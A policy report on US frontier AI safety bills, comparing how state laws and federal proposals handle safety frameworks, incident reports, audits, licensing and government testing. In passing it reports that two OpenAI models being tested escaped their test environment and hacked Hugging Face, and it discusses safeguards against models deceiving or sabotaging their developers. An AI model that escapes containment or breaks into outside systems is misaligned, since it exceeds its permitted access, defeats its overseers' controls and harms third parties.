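# Agency Review, Disclosure and Public Comment in US Frontier AI Safety Bills

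## The bills and the procedural terms needed to read them

Frontier AI safety bills are US state and federal measures aimed at companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Most define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, usually more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bills address much the same harms: dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, caused by a model that helps someone make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. Members of Congress have published a series of proposals since 2023, but Congress has not enacted any.

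The laws and bills rely on a common set of documents. A frontier AI framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A developer publishes a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially changed model. Developers must also tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs). Some bills add an outside audit. A safety finding is a conclusion in these documents, reached by a person or an organisation, that a particular model or the safeguards around it are or are not safe enough.

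A distinction in administrative law that is far older than AI largely determines who in government sees a developer's or evaluator's safety finding and whether the public can respond to it.

### Rules, orders and findings that are neither

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, distinguishes rules from orders. A rule is, roughly, a general requirement that an agency adopts for the future. An order decides a matter involving a particular party. The APA's definition of an order expressly includes licensing, so granting or suspending one company's licence is an order.

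The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, provides for both rules and orders. Section 3 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the print posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. Those requirements would be a rule, binding every developer above a certain size, including companies not yet founded. Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. That would be an order, usually called an emergency order, and it would apply to one company and one model.

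Section 553 of the APA normally requires notice and comment for rules. The agency publishes its proposal, or at least a description of the subjects and issues involved. Anyone may then submit written comments, whether or not the rule would affect them. The agency must consider the comments and publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, which courts have interpreted as requiring it to answer significant comments. An agency that ignores a serious objection risks having the rule struck down in court. Exceptions include interpretive rules, policy statements and cases where the agency has good cause to skip the procedure. Section 3(a) of the FRONTIER Act places every regulation under the Act within section 553.

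Orders carry no such requirement, for reasons that go back to two Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged individual landowners for paving a street, and the Court held that they were entitled to a hearing on what they owed. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent, and the Court held that no owner had a right to be heard individually. A party needs a chance to contest the facts when a decision depends on facts about that party, but individual hearings are impractical for a policy that affects everyone, so people protect themselves through politics instead. Three decades later, Congress added notice and comment for federal agencies, which gives the public a say in decisions of the *Bi-Metallic* kind. The procedures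 for orders developed around the party whose money or licence is at stake, and outsiders have a much smaller role in them.

Even that party does not always get a full hearing. The APA's trial-like procedures apply to an order only where another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. Where no statute does, the APA asks for little, and the Supreme Court held in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) that judges may not add procedures of their own to fill the gap. (The Constitution's guarantee of due process still applies.)

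Congress, however, can add them. Under the Clean Water Act, a regulator must offer an opportunity for a public hearing before it issues a permit to discharge waste into a river, and federal regulations give the public at least 30 days to comment on the draft permit. A discharge permit is an order about one facility, so nothing in US law prevents public comment on a decision about one AI model. But the public has no right to comment on that decision unless the bill provides one.

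Many safety findings are neither rules nor orders. If a developer concludes in its own transparency report that a model is safe to release, the APA does not apply, because no agency has decided anything. The same is normally true when a private auditor reaches that conclusion. Under the FRONTIER Act, private firms licensed by the government would judge the safeguards of the largest developers. The criteria for licensing these firms would be a rule and each licence would be an order, but a firm's finding about a developer's safeguards would be neither.

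State agencies follow their own administrative procedure acts, which draw a broadly similar line. The federal APA does not bind them.

### Public records and redaction

A person who cannot comment on a finding may still be able to read it through a public records request. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for state agencies. These laws generally cover only records that an agency holds or controls, so they usually do not cover a test result that stays on the developer's servers. They also have exemptions. The federal act protects classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it lets Congress exempt other categories by separate statute, so a bill can exempt the reports it requires companies to file. If only part of a record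 is exempt, the federal agency must redact that part and release whatever it can reasonably separate. Under frontier AI bills, the developer often makes the first redactions itself, before it publishes a framework or a report, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety. A right to read a document does not require anyone to consider a reply to it.

### The measures and where they stand

The table lists the main measures by the date they were signed, vetoed, introduced or made public, and gives their status in early December 2026.

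| Date | Measure and who put it forward | Who is covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Bipartisan framework; Sens. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses | Outline only |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047; Sen. Scott Wiener | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and of some costly modified versions | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
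| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act; Sen. Mitt Romney and colleagues | Developers of certain models above 10^26 operations | Lapsed January 2025 |
| September 2025 | California SB 53; Sen. Scott Wiener | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Law; signed September 29, 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938); Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Pending in the Senate |
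| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act; Assemblymember Alex Bores and Sen. Andrew Gounardes | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Law; signed December 2025, later amended, effective January 2027 |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315; Illinois legislature | Much as in California, with outside audits for large developers | Enacted by October 2026 |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act; Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Frontier developers above $50 million in revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | Discussion draft |
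| July 2026 | Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061); Sen. Mark Warner | Providers of models with dangerous capabilities, whatever their computing power | Pending in the Senate |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925); Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Pending in the House |
| September 2026 | Senate talks; Sens. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Developers of the most advanced models | Talks reported; no text published at that time |
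| November 2026 | California recommendations; Gov. Gavin Newsom's administration | Frontier developers | Recommendations only |
| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act; Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Frontier developers | Outline only |

Accounts from different months disagree on the status of Illinois's SB 315. When Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with the federal draft in June 2026, the bill had passed the legislature and was waiting for the governor's signature. By late October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois with California and New York among the states that had enacted frontier legislation. California is the furthest along, and the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats its SB 53 as a law whose effect now depends on how the state implements it.

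The two Obernolte–Trahan texts are easy to confuse. Trahan's office posted the first, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, as a discussion draft dated June 2. It ran to 269 pages and covered AI literacy, layoffs and cybersecurity as well as frontier safety, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The second, the FRONTIER Act, is a much narrower bill that grew out of the broader framework, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on July 23 and its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Only the July text is before Congress, and the two differ on basic points, including who is covered.

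### Who counts as a frontier developer

Most of these measures use computing power to define which models are covered, and developers' finances to set how much they must do. The state laws put the heavier duties on large frontier developers, which in California means companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The June draft used the same figure, Roll Call reported. The FRONTIER Act instead tests both revenue and spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, while a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Anyone else who has trained or begun to train a frontier model falls into a lower category, which has no minimum revenue. The June draft would have fully exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy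 Forum.

The change affects which companies count as large developers. A start-up that has trained a frontier model, earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but falls well short of California's $500 million revenue threshold. An established firm with $600 million in yearly revenue and $300 million in AI spending over three years is large under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act. The state laws and the federal bill all place their fullest disclosure duties on large developers, so the definition determines whose frameworks the public can read.

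The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. This restriction is odd because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, and with those advances a model of a given ability needs less computing power each year. If a dangerous model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the Act, by amending the threshold.

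Warner's bill avoids the problem by not using a numerical threshold. The text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one that shows, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health and safety. This definition will not go out of date as training gets cheaper, but it is harder to apply. A provider cannot know whether the law covers its model until somebody has measured or guessed at what the model can do, and the provider and the government may well disagree.

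Definitions of harm vary too. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft had no such limit, so it could have covered a model that caused the same total harm through many small events. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, says more generally that disagreements over definitions and scope can look minor but have proved serious obstacles to legislation.

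### What lapses in January 2027

A bill that has not become law lapses at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and S. 5061 will all lapse then unless they become law first, and a member who wants to revive one must reintroduce it under a new number. Romney's bill lapsed at the end of the previous Congress, two weeks after its introduction. Outlines and discussion drafts have no formal status to lose, but their writers face the same deadline. Control of Congress also changes in January, following the November 2026 elections, and this can change the committee chairs who decide which bills get a hearing or a vote.

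Some sponsors tried to move sooner. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. In the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), however, Beyer said the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking input on the legislative text.

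The state laws do not expire when a Congress ends, but a later Congress could displace them, which lawyers call preemption. The June draft would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. Jacobs, by contrast, calls the SAFE AI Act a floor on which states may build. The federal bills could therefore take away Californians' existing rights to information as well as create new ones.

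### Three designs

The measures differ most in whom they trust to make the safety finding.

California, New York and Illinois chose to have developers assess their own models, publish a framework and reports, and send certain information to a state office, whose powers vary by state. Illinois adds an independent audit but, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, does not license the auditors. SB 1047 mostly followed the same design, but it went further than its successors and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under this design the public can read a good deal, but the material is largely the company's own conclusions, and there is usually no agency decision to comment on.

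Other proposals have the government approve or test a model before release. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for licences from an independent oversight body. A licence is an order, so there would be an official decision to contest. Their 2025 bill relies on testing instead. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a federal programme in which developers would have to take part and hand over any materials officials request, including model weights and training data. Those who deploy without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The stated purpose, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to supply Congress with the data it needs for federal oversight. The bill leaves licensing as a possibility for later, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that a recommendation for permanent oversight,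 due within 360 days, could include it.

Warner's bill also relies on government access to models. Curi (2026) described it in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* as mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, providers would give the National Security Agency a model's weights and runtime details at least 21 days before release. Having to submit a model for testing burdens a company less than having to win approval, but it can be worse for the public because a test may end in a report that never becomes a formal decision.

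The Senate talks seem to lean towards government control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account in which developers would have a duty of care, the government could block certain releases, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). All of this comes from unnamed aides, a lobbyist and others close to the negotiations, and the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

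The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The government would set the standards for IVOs and leave most of the judging to them. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that earlier versions of a 2026 Virginia bill would have created a similar licensing system, but that the enacted version orders a study instead.

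Some of the November proposals fit more than one of these categories. Jacobs's office describes safety frameworks, incident reporting and targeted emergency authority over dangerous models. Maloy describes outside checks on developers' work, without saying whether officials or private firms would do the checking. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* summarises California's recommendations as calling for baseline standards set by the state, which would go beyond its current filing system. But every frontier safety measure on the list that has become law so far is a version of file and publish.

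## What agencies do with safety reports under the state bills

No state frontier AI law makes an official responsible for approving models or requires one to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough. Officials receive certain reports, must read some of them, and can take a developer to court if it breaks the law. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closest to having the state judge a model's safety, but a court would have made that judgment.

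The table compares the final text of four bills: California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
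| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What officials must review | Nothing specified | Developers' incident reports | Developers' incident reports | Developers' incident reports |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a developer's main duties | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
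| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

### SB 1047: from a review office to the Attorney General

An early version of Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill placed a specialist regulator, the Frontier Model Division, in California's Department of Technology. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the division would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and issued safety standards.

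By June 2024 the bill had moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees state administration, and placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), developers would have sent the division their safety and security protocols (SB 1047's name for frameworks), yearly certifications and incident reports. The division would also have accredited private auditors. The analysis lists no power to reject a certification or hold back a model, and the committee said the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". The auditors would have had more power over releases than the division, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before putting a model to commercial or public use.

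The enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed, dropped the division and the certificate. It kept the board and expanded it to nine members, including specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board would have approved regulations and guidance written by the Government Operations Agency on computing thresholds, audits and the prevention of unreasonable risk. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the board as a new agency that would "oversee the development of these models". This overstates its role, because the board would have had a say over rules for all developers but not over any particular model.

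The bill would have required developers to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance for each model, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess what critical harms the model could cause and how likely it was that following the protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the signing officer had checked compliance. The first statement was due within 30 days after the model's first use or release, so a model could have been in public use for a month before the state received one. The bill did not require the Attorney General to review the statement or reply to it.

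The developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have assessed the developer's internal controls and reported any failure to comply with the bill. The Attorney General would have received a redacted copy of the report and could have asked for the full one.

The Attorney General's main power was to sue, including for an injunction to enforce the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The June version allowed injunctions only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled text kept that condition for the largest fines but not for injunctions, so the state could apparently have sought one earlier.

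To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a judge would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of the three enacted laws calls for a court to make that comparison.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any regulation should be based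 on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities, and should keep pace with the technology.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 did not concern procedure. He did not object to the compliance statement, the audit or the Attorney General's power to sue, and he said he wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His call for adaptability was the closest he came to a procedural complaint. But SB 1047 already required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing thresholds every year, so the veto does not show that he thought a different agency process would have made the bill acceptable.

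### SB 53: reports to an emergency office

Under Wiener's second bill, which Newsom signed a year later, the state receives much less. Two kinds of document go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

Developers must file a critical safety incident report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may also review reports from members of the public.

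Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A model can do damage before its release, for instance by evading the company's own oversight. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer names another reasonable schedule. The California Legislature did not require the office to review the summaries, and gave it no power to demand the underlying assessment or order a change.

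Large developers publish their main safety documents rather than sending them to the office. Each developer posts its framework on its own website and summarizes its risk assessments in each transparency report. Officials and the public can read both, but no one in California's government has to judge whether a framework is adequate.

The wording of the framework duty leaves little room for such a judgment anyway. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. A company could set its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge so high that no model is ever likely to reach it, and it would probably still comply if its framework covered all ten subjects, it followed the framework, and its public statements were honest.

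Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the transparency provisions. Developers can be sued for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, or failing to follow their own framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, even though smaller ones have some of the same duties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

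SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General power to stop a release, but SB 53 does not. SB 53 does leave other laws in place, including California's general unfair competition law, which allows the state to seek injunctions against unlawful business practices. A court might therefore order a developer to follow its framework, but the commitments it enforced would still be ones the developer had written. The Attorney General also receives reports from employees who believe their company has broken the law or created a serious danger.

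The Department of Technology must separately recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them.

The final amendments to SB 53 weakened it. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill lost a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and a power for the Attorney General to issue regulations, both removed to address opponents' concerns. When announcing that the bill had been signed, the California Governor's Office (2025) described the reporting channel as the law's safety measure, and whistleblower protection and civil penalties as its accountability measures.

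### New York: an office that can ask for more

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also had objections, but she negotiated amendments to address them. When she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on March 27, 2026. The version the legislature originally passed barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not.

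New York's RAISE Act creates a dedicated office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. Developers must report an incident to the office within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. The office must review these reports and consider passing them to the Attorney General. Developers must also send the office summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless it agrees to a different schedule.

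A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, main owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the New York State Senate's text does not make filing depend on any finding that a model is safe. If a developer fails to file or gives false information, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Penalties for breaking the law's main safety duties require a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

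The office's most important power may be its authority to make rules, which could include further reporting and publication duties. The law specifically mentions information gathered after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. New York could therefore start collecting the frameworks that California leaves on company websites, though the law gives the office no express power to reject one. Developers fund the office through an assessment, so its budget need not compete directly with other state programmes.

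### Illinois: a private auditor checks compliance

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in the summer of 2026, the Daily Herald reported. Developers send incident reports to two offices, the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and both must review them. Large developers also file a yearly disclosure statement similar to the one New York requires.

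Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety and can see unredacted material, although the developer may restrict copying or require the work to take place on its premises.

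The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Because the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must examine what the developer did as well as what it published. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

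The Illinois General Assembly did not require either body to review or respond to the audit. An unfavourable audit gives the Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties for breaches of the main duties, better evidence for a lawsuit, but it does not by itself stop a model's release or trigger a fine. The law also does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a company with weak safeguards could receive a clean audit if it had described them honestly and applied them consistently.

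### Enforcement in 2026

New York's office and the Illinois agency have had no mandatory reports to review this year because both states' laws take effect in January 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services has been able to receive reports since January 2026, but these are exempt from public-records requests. The first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so the law provides no official count to outsiders before then.

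In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made an early public accusation under SB 53, against OpenAI over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards against a model at that level deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI disputed that it had violated the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

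OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had not found this ability in testing. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

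The dispute shows how much SB 53 leaves to the developer. OpenAI wrote the commitment, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. No official had to approve OpenAI's interpretation before the release, and the Midas Project could not force an official to rule on it afterwards. But the accusation had legal weight only because SB 53 had made a voluntary commitment enforceable.

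In a more serious incident in late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company did so on its own.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Breaking into another company's systems does not count on its own.

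SB 1047 used a broader definition that covered autonomous behaviour no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The vetoed bill would so probably have required a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Calvin welcomed the specific request but mocked the company's account of its earlier support for the law.

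California Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need an incident report to act. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that around the same time, Bonta said his team was also looking closely at Anthropic.

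In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance doctrine is much older than SB 53 and does not depend on it. Deceptive safety claims could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but California's older consumer-protection laws also cover deception. The suit shows that the state can act forcefully after an incident, but it provides little evidence about whether the filing system can catch a problem beforehand.

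### Whether filing is enough

Critics object that a developer can comply with these laws by setting itself easy standards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. A company that promises less also has fewer commitments to breach. It can change an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

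The California Legislature's findings in SB 53 suggest why a state might require reports without approving developers' frameworks. The Legislature found that developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Mandatory reports would give the government and the public better information, and the Legislature acknowledged that further legislation may be necessary as models change. On this view, a state that started approving frameworks now would have to set standards with little evidence, and its approval might reassure the public without good reason. Publication also lets outside experts find broken promises, as the Midas Project claims to have done.

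This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but disclosure works only if companies report the right events to someone who has to review them. The July hack did not have to be reported, so even an expert reviewer at the Office of Emergency Services would have had no mandatory report to examine. A broader definition of an incident would fix that without creating a licensing system. It would not help when a company's framework is weak from the start, because someone would need the authority to call it weak. The baseline standards that Newsom's administration recommended in November may be a step toward that.

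## Federal proposals for approval or government testing before release

Several federal proposals would let a national agency examine a frontier model before its release and, in some versions, block the release. California, New York and Illinois did not grant this authority. Congress has enacted none of the federal proposals, but in June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to new models from two companies without any new statute.

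### Licences and permits

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley set out the earliest of these proposals in the one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have had to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it. To qualify, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have worked under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

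The senators published no legislative text. Their framework set no standard for a safe model, no time limit for a decision and no penalty for releasing a model without a licence. It left open whether a licensed company would need separate approval for each new model. The licence conditions mostly concerned how a company runs itself, so one licence might have covered many releases, more like a bank charter than a drug approval.

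In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill with a more detailed procedure, the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The draft sorted AI systems into levels of concern, at first mainly by computing power. A developer at the high-concern level, with a threshold initially set at 10^26 operations, would have needed permits from a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The agency would have judged whether the applicant's precautions were adequate against major security risks, including an AI system permanently escaping human control. Developers of plainly narrow tools could have claimed a quick exemption. No member of Congress introduced the draft.

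The model bill would have required developers to get permission before training a high-concern system and again before releasing it. A check at release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that is still inside the company, as when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026. But regulators deciding whether to permit training would have to rely on predictions about the model, because it would not yet exist to be tested.

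Government approval still has supporters in Congress. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Sen. Bernie Sanders have introduced an Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law meeting several conditions. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), one condition is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release, considering health, privacy and civil rights as well as safety. The bill creates pressure for an approval system but leaves its design to a later Congress.

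### A review office in the Commerce Department

The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* has the most detailed approval procedure. Sen. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill shortly before it lapsed. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a new Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience.

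The Under Secretary would have had a year to design an evaluation of whether a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline of what a person could do without a frontier model. Rival models already on the market apparently would not have counted toward that baseline, so a model could have failed even if it was no more dangerous than one already in use.

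The developer would have run the evaluation itself, notified the office in writing and submitted the results. The Under Secretary would then have decided whether to open a review. In a review, officials would have scored the results against a standard rubric, asked for more material if they needed it, and decided whether the developer had sufficiently guarded against dangerous outputs. They would have had 90 days from the day the office accepted the developer's notice, but the bill set no deadline for accepting it.

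If the model still posed national security risks that had not been sufficiently mitigated, the Under Secretary could have prohibited its deployment, and would have had to explain the decision to the developer. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. A developer that skipped the evaluation or the notice would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day.

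The bill did not expressly require developers to wait for the result. It banned deployment only of models that the Under Secretary had already prohibited, so a company that had filed its results could apparently have released the model on the first day of a 90-day review. The Secretary of Commerce could have issued regulations on timing, which might have closed the gap. Without such regulations, a prohibition could have come too late for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them.

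The review also depended heavily on the developer's own testing. A company that did a poor job of drawing out its model's abilities would have produced reassuring results, and officials would have had to spot the problem in the paperwork or in any extra material they requested. The bill barred the Under Secretary from requiring the evaluation to cover anything beyond the five listed risks. The Under Secretary could have required a test of whether a model deceives its operators only to the extent that it bore on one of those risks.

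The Romney bill had gaps, but it would have produced an official finding about a particular model, with reasons, by a predictable date. The later testing bills mostly don't require such a finding.

### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, S. 2938, replaces the licence in their earlier framework with a duty to take part in government testing. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The department could require a developer to hand over its code, training data, model weights and details of the model's design. It would offer standardised, classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to break the model's safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks.

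The tests would cover a much wider range of problems than Romney's evaluation, including deception by the model, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets. They would also cover loss of control, defined as any system behaving contrary to its instructions. A literal reading of that definition would include many ordinary errors.

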